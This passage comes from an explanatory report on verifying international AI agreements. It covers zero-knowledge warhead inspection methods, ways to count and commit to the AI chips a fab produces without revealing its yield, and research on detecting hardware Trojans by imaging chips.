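| Added through a real warhead | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| Total for a real warhead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Added through a fake | 70 | 80 | 90 |
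| Total for the fake | 100 | 140 | 100 |

For a real warhead, the inspector sees a total of 100 everywhere, which they could have predicted before the visit. The fake blocks too few neutrons in the middle, so the total there is 140.

The owner could cheat by preloading the middle detector with 20 bubbles to match the fake. The inspector's random choice is meant to prevent this. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the inspection as follows:

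1. The two sides agree on the total number of bubbles and on a reference warhead. The inspector might choose one from a missile in service, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.
2. The owner preloads a set of detectors for each warhead, out of the inspector's sight, and does this for every angle and neutron energy that the inspector might request.
3. The inspector picks an angle and an energy, then decides at random which set goes behind which warhead, including the reference.
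4. The owner exposes the warheads to the neutrons. Both sides use their own counters to check that the source produces the agreed amount.
5. They count the bubbles and apply a statistical test that they agreed on beforehand.
6. The inspector chooses some of the detectors for a further test. Pressure turns their bubbles back into droplets, and a new exposure shows whether they work properly.

With one reference and one fake, a cheating owner would prepare one honest set and one that matched the fake. Half the time, the inspector would put them behind the wrong objects, and the reference would show 60 bubbles in the middle and the fake 140. The owner's chance of escaping detection would be 1 in 2 after one round and 1 in 32 after five. The inspector would therefore have about a 97% chance of catching the fake within five rounds, slightly higher than the 95% confidence that Glaser (2015) gave.

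With more warheads, the owner's best strategy is to make all of them fake except the reference. The owner's chance of success in one round is then at most

*chance of evasion = 1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)*

where *n* is the number of objects, including the reference, and β is the chance that a fake passes despite having the wrong detectors. With ten objects and a β of 10%, the chance is 19%. More rounds would reduce it further.

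Random variation in the bubble counts could also reveal something about the warhead. The counts always fluctuate, and the fluctuations grow with the number of neutrons. If the owner could put exactly 60 bubbles into the middle detector every time, only the 40 made by neutrons that came through the warhead would vary. After many tests, an inspector could work out the 40 from the size of the variation. The owner therefore has to use neutrons to make the preloaded bubbles too, so that the total of 100 varies as it would with no warhead there.

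### From simulations to metal cubes

In 2012 Glaser and colleagues used computer simulations to show that an early version of a warhead inspection system could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. They later acknowledged, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, that they still had to demonstrate a practical system.

Philippe and colleagues did the first experiment, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of warheads. They arranged the cubes in a pattern, covered them with a black box and put seven detectors behind them. They tested one matching pattern and four altered ones, ten times each. The expected total was 1,191 bubbles per detector over the ten tests.

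| Object under the box | Chance that a matching object would look at least this different |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in a million billion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in a million billion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than 1 in a million billion |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching pattern gave a flat result that revealed nothing about the cubes, and three of the fakes were obvious. The last fake was borderline. If inspectors rejected every object that unusual, they would also reject about one genuine object in 77. Philippe and colleagues suggested more tests or a tighter criterion for small changes like this. They used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment does not show how well the method would detect a skilfully made fake warhead.

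Other researchers looked for better measurements. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated a test with slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb in distinctive ways, so a fake made of the wrong material is harder to pass off. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes an "encrypting filter" that does a similar job to the preloaded bubbles. The filter is a piece of material that the owner puts in the beam. It is thick where the warhead's core is thin, so the inspector measures only the two together. The researchers simulated this using five minutes of measurements from a real neutron beam.

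*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) deals with records instead of measurements. Its prototype software uses cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads without revealing operational details. The software includes a Russian standard hash function and a way to combine hash functions, so neither country has to rely entirely on the other's. As with wafer records, someone would still have to match the warhead records to the real objects.

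### The reference warhead and other weak points

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could be useful with many kinds of detector. But they saw no way to do without a trusted reference, because if every object were an empty container, all of them would match and pass. The reference also has to be present at every inspection, so the inspecting party must be sure that nobody has swapped it since the last one.

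Marleau and colleagues also found several ways for secrets to leak. If the warhead is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges show up as too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. The inspector sees part of the preload if the neutron source stops early, and all of it if the source never starts. Errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. To prove that the equipment can reject a fake, the owner would have to let it reject one, and that result might reveal something about the real warhead.

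They suggested mixing up the detectors before counting, so that the inspector would know one detector had the wrong total but not where it had been. This would hide the shape of the warhead, although the size of the error might still reveal something. Repeating a test is also much slower with warheads than with computer files. Each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and the group doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per warhead.

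### From railcars to wafer boxes

The size rule at Votkinsk would not work the same way at a fab, because few vehicles could hold an SS-20 but AI chips fit in almost any bag. At 60 dies to a wafer, 40,000 bare AI dies would weigh roughly 60 kilograms, and staff could carry them out in a few suitcases. Proposals for checks at fab gates therefore have to cover people, rubbish and supply lorries as well as the main shipments.

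Those shipments are easier to handle. Fabs normally ship whole wafers in boxes of 25 to other companies or sites, which cut them up and package the chips. A fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month would ship about 4,000 boxes, or roughly 900 a week. That is about twice the number of vehicles that came and went at Magna. The 40,000 hidden chips would fill 27 boxes, which would be hard to get past a guarded gate unless the fab's own staff cut up the wafers first.

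The inspectors would also need an equivalent of the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles' second stages. They could use die size, as the 2025 US foundry rule does, but it is only a partial guide. The dies form a regular grid on the wafer, so a camera too coarse to show any circuits could still measure them. The fab would have to open the boxes somewhere clean enough to protect the wafers.

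A trusted reference should be easier to find for a chip than for a warhead. Inspectors could buy copies of an AI processor in several countries, without telling the manufacturer, and compare them with chips from the fab. They could not do this with a chip that its designer uses only in its own data centres or sells only to an army. A match would also show only that the chips were the same, so the comparison would miss a hardware Trojan present in every copy.

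The neutron test itself is unlikely to work on chips. Philippe's team had to detect a missing two-inch cube, whereas a Trojan might consist of a few transistors among billions. An inspector would need a far sharper image, and aligning two chips precisely enough would be extremely difficult. Even a slight misalignment could expose part of the layout. Two good chips also differ slightly at that scale, so the test would have to ignore normal variation without missing a deliberate change.

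Such an elaborate test may not be worth the effort for a chip on public sale, since anyone can already examine it. Inspecting unreleased chips and unfinished wafers could reveal more secrets. Inspectors could still use the warhead researchers' simpler ideas on them, such as choosing at the last minute which box to examine and which copy of a device to use. They would also have good reason to avoid complicated electronics, because one of the sides may have made the chips inside the scanner. Soviet inspectors used a tape measure at Magna, and a film camera could probably record the size of a die.

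## Proposals for counting the chips a fab produces

Researchers have adapted several of these arms-control methods to count the chips a fab makes. Chip companies have sometimes done something similar for themselves, with one or more employees watching over a production run and then following the chips to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

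Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Six of them include tracking chip production, but only three include inspections of fabs.

### Meters, gates and floor plans

In an appendix to a study of nuclear treaties, Baker worked out how the same methods might apply to AI chips. Under a hypothetical agreement, each state would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, as well as the machines that make them. Baker describes this system only to show that methods with a successful history could work for AI chips, and does not recommend it.

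A fab might report fewer chips than it made. To catch this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, looking for undeclared purchases of materials, and watching the gates for undeclared shipments. A fab might also install undeclared machines. Inspectors would then search for them, compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms, and check the gates for incoming machines or parts.

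Baker doesn't specify which machines should carry the instruments, and the choice would affect both accuracy and secrecy. If a counter on the EUV machines recorded 300,000 wafer passes in a month, the fab could have processed 15,000 wafers with 20 passes each, or 20,000 with 15 each. To know which, the inspector would need the number of EUV layers, which is part of the recipe. A counter at a step that every wafer goes through exactly once, such as when its number is read at the start, would give a better count and reveal less. A power meter would be much less precise, because a fab uses a lot of electricity just to keep its air clean and its machines ready.

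Some purchases can help inspectors check how many chips a fab produces. The number of blank wafers a fab buys limits how many it can process, although it uses some of them to test its machines. Counting high-bandwidth memory may be even more useful. If an AI processor needs eight stacks and a packaging plant has received 4 million, the plant can finish at most 500,000 processors, whatever the yield on the logic dies. However, a plant could stockpile memory before the agreement began, and a few AI chips don't use high-bandwidth memory.

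Baker counts at least five layers of defence against anyone who tried to collect many chips in secret, and thinks some of them could catch at least 90% of attempts. This is a judgement based on how similar methods worked in arms control, not a measurement at a fab. The layers also give less protection if they can fail together. If three independent checks each missed half of all violations, one violation in eight would escape all of them. But a fab keeps its own machine data, purchase records and shipping papers, and a government that ordered it to falsify one of these could order it to falsify the others. The sales records of a wafer supplier or memory maker in another country would be better evidence.

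### How feasible is "feasible"?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), rates dozens of ways to check an AI agreement. It gives inspections and continuous monitoring of fabs a "high" rating and estimates that states could start within a year. Inspectors would check the fab's capacity, audit its stock, install cameras and interview employees. The paper gives tracking materials and parts a "medium" rating and an estimate of one to three years, partly because many of the raw materials also go into other chips.

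A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. For both ratings, Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. They also leave the details of tracking chip production to future work.

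*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection, including at fabs, as "currently deployable". The evidence comes mostly from data centres and nuclear inspections. Ansari also notes that Wasil and colleagues thought fab inspections needed some further research, but no fundamentally new technology. Their more cautious view seems better supported, since nobody has published a trial at a leading fab.

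*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. A new technical body would track every AI chip from the fab to its installation in a declared data centre. It would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's executive council could also cap annual production to prevent any country from building up a large stock before leaving the treaty.

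The threat of a shutdown would give chipmakers a strong reason to cooperate. It could also let a government harm a competitor by rejecting the monitoring at the competitor's fabs, so the treaty would need clear standards for adequate monitoring. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex, so most of the questions that matter to a foundry are still open.

Scher and colleagues say that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, but that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function. AI chips are easy to distinguish mainly once they are packaged, so they would be easier to count at that stage. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, so there would be few sites to watch.

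Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide registry in which fabs would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare the entries with the fab's output logs, customs documents and chip purchases by large cloud companies. The purchase data could expose a false report without revealing how the fab makes its chips. The output logs are more likely to reveal trade secrets, unless the fab removes everything except the totals.

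The proposals contain fairly little about how to protect a fab's secrets, so most of the protections in the table are adapted from methods used in arms control or commercial audits.

| Measure | What the inspector learns | Secret at risk | What could protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on machines | How many wafers pass a step | Number of layers and order of steps | One counter, at a step that each wafer goes through once |
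| Purchase monitoring | The most wafers or processors the plant could make | Materials in the recipe, suppliers and prices | Tracking only blank wafers and memory stacks |
| Gate checks | How many wafers or chips leave | Volumes and customers | Sealed boxes with coded destinations |
| Plan verification | Whether there are hidden rooms | Capacity and weak points of the site | Plans that stay at the fab, and an agreed route |
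| Visits, cameras and interviews | Whether the declared capacity is plausible | Equipment list | Covered machines, fixed camera angles and designated staff |
| Chip registry | Which chips exist and who bought them | Customers, and sometimes yield | Coded identifiers and a cryptographic commitment |
| Supervised destruction of scrap | That nobody can use the rejects | Yield | Sealed containers filled to a standard weight |

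### Ten thousand wafers and 128,000 uncertain chips

The number of dies that fit on a wafer is approximately

*dies per wafer = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)*

where *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *A* is the area of a die. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a large AI die of 800 square millimetres, dividing one area by the other gives 88. The rest of the formula subtracts about 24 for incomplete dies at the round edge, which leaves about 64.

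Suppose a fab processes 10,000 of these wafers, with 640,000 dies. At a yield of 60% it gets 384,000 good chips, and at 80% it gets 512,000. An inspector who counted every wafer correctly, but knew only that the yield was between 60% and 80%, would be unsure about 128,000 chips. Baker assumes that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, so the fab could hide enough chips for a violation without hiding any wafers.

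The inspector could close the gap by counting the scrap. If there were 192,000 rejects, the fab must have made 448,000 good chips. But the inspector would then also know that the yield was 70%. Weighing the scrap would reveal this too, because a bare die of this size weighs about 1.44 grams, so 277 kilograms of rejects would mean about 192,000 dies.

A rejected die may still be useful, because designers often sell large processors with the faulty sections switched off. For example, a common version of Nvidia's H100 uses 132 of the 144 main processing blocks on the die. A fab could set aside dies that failed a customer's standard and assemble them into slower processors. To check that a rejected die was useless, an inspector would need the designer's test program, which could reveal how the circuits work.

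The wafer count has its own uncertainty, because production takes about three months. The inspector would have to calculate

*wafers finished = wafers started + opening stock − closing stock − wafers scrapped*

where the stock is the wafers still in production. If the fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, about 30,000 are in production at any time. A 1% error in counting them would be 300 wafers, or 19,200 dies. Inspectors could reduce the error by reading each wafer's number when it enters and leaves production, without following it through the steps in between.

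### Hiding the yield

Cryptography offers a way to prove the total without opening the daily records. The fab would publish a commitment to each day's output, in the form

*C = gˣhʳ*

where *x* is the number of good chips, *r* is a random number that hides it, and *g* and *h* are public values in a mathematical system that makes it impractical to work backwards from *C*. Multiplying the commitments for a month gives a commitment to the sum of all the *x*'s. The fab then reveals this sum and the sum of the random numbers. The inspector can check that they match without learning how many chips the fab made on any particular day.

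The fab would also have to prove that each daily figure was between zero and the number of dies it had tested. Otherwise it could enter a negative number on one day to cancel out chips made on another. Efficient cryptographic proofs can show this without revealing the figure.

An inspector who had counted the 10,000 wafers could still work out the average yield from the total, so it would be safer to prove only that the total was within the agreed limit. With a limit of 500,000, the inspector would learn that the yield was at most 78%, which would be much less useful to a competitor.

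None of this proves that the daily figures are true. An inspector could check them by choosing a few wafers at random and comparing their good dies with the records, but even a small sample is enough to estimate the yield. Ten wafers contain 640 dies, so an inspector who saw their test results could estimate an average yield of 70% to within roughly four percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the faults were unevenly spread. A neutral auditor could instead do the comparison and report only whether the records were accurate. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford paper mainly about tampering with chips, also recommends neutral verifiers and ways to share data without exposing it.

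Destroying the scrap under seal would depend less on the fab's records. It could work as follows:

1. Each box of wafers travels to a declared packaging plant under seal. A device compares the seals that leave the fab with those that arrive, and tells the inspectors only whether any are missing.
2. The plant's staff test and cut up the wafers. They put every reject in a sealed container and add blank silicon until the container reaches a standard weight.
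3. Inspectors watch the containers go into a shredder that they have examined beforehand. They don't open the containers or learn how many real dies are inside.
4. Inspectors count the finished processors as they leave the plant.

The plant would gain nothing by putting good chips in the containers, since the shredder would destroy them too. Inspectors would know how many processors had left the plant, but not how many wafers or rejects there had been. To keep its yield secret, the plant would also need to send containers at fixed intervals, so that their number did not reveal the amount of scrap.

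The main weakness is that someone could smuggle chips out before they reached the shredder or the final count. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the plant's exits as closely as a fab's. Engineers also keep some faulty dies to find out what went wrong. They could examine these in a locked room at the plant and send them to the shredder afterwards.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would count every broken or defective chip in a stock of AI chips as working until officials had certified its destruction, which would avoid arguments about which chips work. If the same rule applied to dies at the fab, a foundry could not hide good dies by calling them scrap. But inspectors would learn the yield if they certified each destroyed die separately, so the foundry would need certificates for whole containers instead.

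### A sealed record of every chip

Inspectors also need to know whether a chip they find in a data centre was part of the fab's declared output. The blogger nacicankaya has proposed that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to the identifiers of all the AI chips it has made.

Modern processors usually have an electronic chip identifier, which a machine writes during wafer testing by blowing fuses in the die. It typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read the number by connecting an inexpensive adapter to the test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package. A smuggler could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but restoring a blown fuse would require exposing the silicon, rebuilding part of the circuit with an ion beam and repackaging the chip. A laboratory could look for traces of this work.

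nacicankaya infers that TSMC must have an archive of these numbers, since it would need one to trace faults. TSMC has not confirmed this publicly. The proposal is to put the archive into a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, and publish only the code at the top.

Suppose a batch has four chips, A, B, C and D. The fab adds a random number to each identifier and hashes the result, which gives four codes. It hashes A's code together with B's, and C's together with D's. It then hashes the two new codes together to get a single code, the root. If anyone later changed an identifier, the recomputed root would no longer match the original.

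Years later, an inspector finds chip A in a data centre and reads its identifier. The fab supplies A's random number, B's code and the joint code for C and D. The inspector can then calculate the root and compare it with the published one. If they match, chip A was in the record, and the inspector has learned nothing about the identifiers of the other three. For a batch of a million chips, the fab would need to supply only 20 codes, because the number of entries doubles with each level of the tree.

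This would cost very little. Web browsers already use the same method to check the certificates that identify websites, and public logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion of them since 2013. nacicankaya argues that TSMC should publish the root soon, because a record is more credible if it predates the dispute it helps to settle.

The root doesn't show how many chips are in the record. A fab could declare a million chips but include 1.2 million identifiers, and each extra chip would pass an inspection. The fab would also have to prove the number of entries. A list of all the identifiers would do this, but it could also reveal the yield. If the identifiers include positions on the wafer, the missing positions show which dies failed.

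A competitor could buy a few dozen processors and try to estimate a fab's output from their lot and wafer numbers, much as Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured tanks during the Second World War. The fab could prevent this by encrypting each identifier before writing it into the die, and keeping the key.

The most serious weakness is that the record may be false from the start. A fab could leave out some of the chips it makes, and the commitment would preserve the incomplete list. nacicankaya considers this "somewhat contrived" for chips that TSMC has already made, because a government would have had to foresee years ago that it would want secret chips, then pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing.

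That reply is fairly convincing for TSMC's past production, but it doesn't work for chips made after an agreement, when governments would have an obvious reason to cheat. It is also much less convincing for Chinese fabs, because China's government has known since at least 2022 that the United States wants to limit its supply of AI chips. The record would still make secret chips harder to use, because their owner could not put them in a declared data centre without risking discovery. But inspectors would have to find one of these chips before they could show that it was missing from the record.

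A dishonest fab could also write the same identifier into two dies, declare one and hide the other. Either die would match the record, so inspectors would notice only if they found both. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not withstand a determined state. They suggest giving each chip a secret cryptographic key or using tiny random differences in the silicon as a fingerprint. They estimate that this would take one to three years. A fingerprint would work better against a dishonest fab, because the fab could copy a key it had installed. Ansari notes that researchers still need to establish how secure and practical such fingerprints are.

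### How many chips to check

With a reliable list, inspectors would not need to look at every chip. They could choose identifiers at random and ask the owners to show them those chips. Suppose *M* of the *N* chips on the list are missing. The chance that a single random check picks one that is present is 1 − *M*/*N*, and the chance that *n* checks all do so is (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, the inspectors need

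*n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)*

Baker adapted this formula from one by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. It allows for inspectors picking the same chip twice, so it slightly overstates the number of checks needed. If 10,000 chips are missing from a list of 1,000,000, about 230 checks give a 90% chance of finding out.

| Missing chips | Chips on the list | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
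|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 230 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 23,000 | 46,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000,000 | 4,600 | 9,200 |

Raising the probability of detecting a theft from 90% to 99% only doubles the work. Detecting a much smaller theft takes far more work, so the parties would have to agree on how many missing chips would matter. A single missing chip might also result from a clerical error, so the inspectors would need a rule for when to investigate further.

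The formula works only if the owner cannot prepare for a particular check. An owner might claim that missing chips had just left for another site, so Baker suggests requiring storage facilities and data centres to keep each chip for a minimum time before sending it on, so that inspectors can get to it. Inspectors should also wait until the last minute to announce what they have chosen to check, or the owner might bring in chips from elsewhere.

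The owner might also show inspectors fake equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The paper treats the case as a warning that people can stage an on-site inspection. It recommends testing whether the equipment works and checking serial-number stickers for tampering. Reading the identifier from the chip itself would be safer than relying on a sticker but would take longer.

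As with Epoch AI's tally of chip owners, random checks cannot find chips that the fab never declared. If a fab made 1,010,000 chips and declared 1,000,000, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing wrong.

### What the checks would cost

Baker compared the work likely to be involved in inspecting AI chips with that of nuclear inspections. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. When Baker wrote, there were perhaps 100 to 1,000 large data centres, only some of which had advanced AI chips. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs, and an agreement would cover only those that could make AI chips. Visiting all these sites several times a year would take about as much work as the IAEA's inspections.

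To test whether the system could grow, Baker imagined a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, over a hundred times Epoch AI's recent estimate. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. Baker roughly estimates that the IAEA examines 140,000 items a year, plus 25,000 seals. The upper figure for chips is several times higher, but a world that could afford so many chips would probably be much richer.

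Baker also estimated that even if each check put 100 chips out of use for a day, the lost computing time would be only about 0.006% of the year's total. By comparison, nuclear plants might lose about two days of production a year to inspections.

This estimate assumes that inspectors could check a fab without stopping production, and Baker acknowledges that the cost could be much higher if they couldn't. If a fab processed 100,000 wafers a month and sold them for $15,000 each, a two-day stop would cost it about $100 million in sales. The inspectors would cost far less. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors at a missile plant, and the same number at each of 20 sites would total 600 people. Fabs would therefore have good reason to prefer permanent checks at the gates, even if these needed more staff than occasional visits to the production floor.

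### Legal and commercial barriers

Koopmanschap and Barten studied only whether verification was technically possible. They acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems might stop it before technical ones do. This seems likely for fabs, since TSMC's contracts protect its customers' information and Taiwanese law restricts what the company can show to foreigners.

Governments can remove some of these barriers. Scher and colleagues note that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by an AI treaty and accept inspections without formally joining, much as it accepts the rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chinese government might object to any wording that treated Taiwan as a state, but it would want inspectors at the fabs that make most American AI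 chips.

The commercial objections would be easier to meet if the rules applied to every leading fab at once, because a customer could not avoid inspectors by moving its orders from TSMC to Samsung. Foundries would still worry about losing their lead to a competitor that learned too much. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but argue that this risk is justified to avoid human extinction. A government that thought extinction was much less likely might reasonably refuse to take that risk.

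A government might also order its own fab to help it cheat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their main layers of verification. Hiding a few thousand wafers would require help from people in production, testing and transport, and any of them might talk. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues think it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, since that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Employees in an authoritarian country, or in one that saw the secret chips as vital to its defence, might well keep quiet.

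A production count would miss the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist, so inspectors would have to look for those separately. The count would become more useful as the old chips wore out or became outdated, which typically takes a few years. Ansari warns that chipmaking may spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to monitor, though Koopmanschap and Barten think this spread is unlikely in the next few years. Counting at fabs could start sooner than methods that need new security features inside the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that these features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

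If production monitoring proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips. Inspectors would have no reason to ask about yield, because even one new AI chip would be a violation. They would still have to check that a fab producing phone chips was not also making AI chips. Most foundries would probably rather reveal their yield than lose their AI chip business.

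## Checking a finished chip against its design

An inspector can count every chip without knowing what the chips contain. In 2025, China raised this concern about a chip its companies wanted to buy.

### China's demand over the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors (hidden ways to reach or control a device) in its H20 chip and to hand over supporting material. Nvidia had designed the H20, an AI chip, to fit within American export limits. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, the regulator cited unnamed American experts for the claim that Nvidia could already track its chips and turn them off remotely, and mentioned calls by US lawmakers for such features. In May two members of the House of Representatives had introduced the Chip Security Act, which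 would require high-end chips to include mechanisms for detecting smuggling.

The US government had blocked sales of the H20 to China in April and allowed them again about two weeks before the summons. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. It could still put buyers off.

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. In a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that built-in kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with a backdoor for the government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia named "independent validation" as part of good product security, but offered no evidence about the H20's circuits.

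China could have looked for evidence itself by buying H20s, recording everything they sent over a network, studying their firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) and taking some apart. An unexplained transmission would have been strong evidence of a back door, but finding nothing would have proved much less, because a back door can stay inactive until someone sends the right command.

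Nvidia, the suspect, could have shown the design and firmware to a laboratory that both sides accepted, but a layout file is the designer's own account of the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that a checker who doesn't trust the designer must confirm both that the chip matches the claimed design and that the design has no back doors. Comparing the chip with its layout file confirms only the match. Designers also normally have the authority to sign firmware updates, so Nvidia could in principle change how a clean chip behaves after the inspection.

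Chinese officials then reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20. A year later they let in a limited number of H200s, a more powerful chip of the same generation, under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per buyer, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Concerns about back doors would have applied about equally to the H200, so Beijing probably also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

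### What an examiner would be looking for

A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger and a payload. A rare event, such as a particular sequence of numbers, activates the trigger, and the payload then does the damage, for example by leaking a secret key or stopping the chip. A foundry can insert a Trojan by adding, replacing or removing circuits, according to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019).

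Adding circuits is difficult because the foundry has to find empty space on the die and run a wire from there to the part it wants to attack. It can't enlarge the die, because the customer would notice, and it normally has only about three months before delivery. A designer can make this harder by filling the gaps and crowding the wiring around sensitive circuits. Trippel and colleagues analysed more than 60 layouts of three designs protected in this way. Some of the defences did nothing useful, and others still left an attacker with tens to thousands of places to put a Trojan.

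Ordinary factory tests are unlikely to find a well-designed Trojan, because a tester who feeds numbers into the chip and checks the answers will almost certainly never hit the trigger. Measuring how much power the chip draws can expose a large Trojan, since the extra circuits use electricity, but researchers have built Trojans too small to detect reliably this way. An examiner who wants better evidence has to look at the circuits.

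### Taking the chip apart

The transistors are at the bottom of a chip, under a dozen or more layers of metal wiring. An examiner can map the complete wiring by starting at the top, removing one layer at a time and photographing each. Starting from the back and looking only at the transistors is quicker.

At that level a chip consists mostly of standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each do one simple job, such as combining two signals. The foundry supplies a library of several hundred types, and the design software places copies of them in rows. Filler cells, which do nothing, fill the gaps. Each working cell connects to the wiring above through tiny metal contacts called vias, and the pattern of vias helps identify the cell.

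A German and Belgian team used the quicker method in Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023):

1. They milled most of the silicon off the back of the chip and dissolved the rest with a chemical, choline hydroxide.
2. A scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons to show details too small for visible light, took thousands of pictures. Software stitched them together. One chip needed 4,225.
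3. The software lined up the result with the layout file. Small stitching errors had stretched the picture into a slight trapezoid, so it had to correct the perspective as well as the size and angle.
4. It cut out a separate picture of every cell.
5. Where the layout file showed a filler cell, the software looked for vias, which would mean that someone had added a working cell. It compared every other cell with a cell of the same type elsewhere on the chip.

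### Forty planted changes

Thorben Moos had designed several chips for a doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. The team couldn't alter finished chips, so a "red team" altered the files, making ten changes at random positions for each of four chips. The "blue team" then had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
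|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of microscopy | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

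The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* reports that a single hair could hide a whole row on the 28-nanometre chip, and suggests using a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips.

These results are encouraging for small, older chips, but much less so for an AI processor. The main die in Nvidia's H100 covers 814 square millimetres, about 850 times the area that the team examined at 28 nanometres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover it. At the same error rate, it would produce about 300,000 false alarms, which would take one person 5,000 hours to check at a minute each. A laboratory could use many microscopes, and faster ones, but it would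 also have to resolve much smaller details.

The team looked only at the lowest layer, so the results don't cover changes to the wiring above. The newest processes also make chips harder to examine from the back. Intel's 18A process, for instance, supplies power through wires on the back of the chip, which an examiner would have to remove first.

### Cells that look alike

The three changes may have been missed because the pictures were blurred, or because the cells really do look alike, in which case a better microscope would be of limited help. To find out which, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They averaged many copies of each cell to remove the blur, then compared the via patterns of cells that have the same width but different functions.

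Dorschel and colleagues found near-identical pairs of cells in all four libraries. At 28 nanometres, five pairs had exactly the same pattern. The average similarity between different cells was also higher, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the three older processes. They expect cells to be even more alike on newer processes, because denser chips have more regular layouts. That is plausible, but they had only one library for each process and none newer than 28 nanometres.

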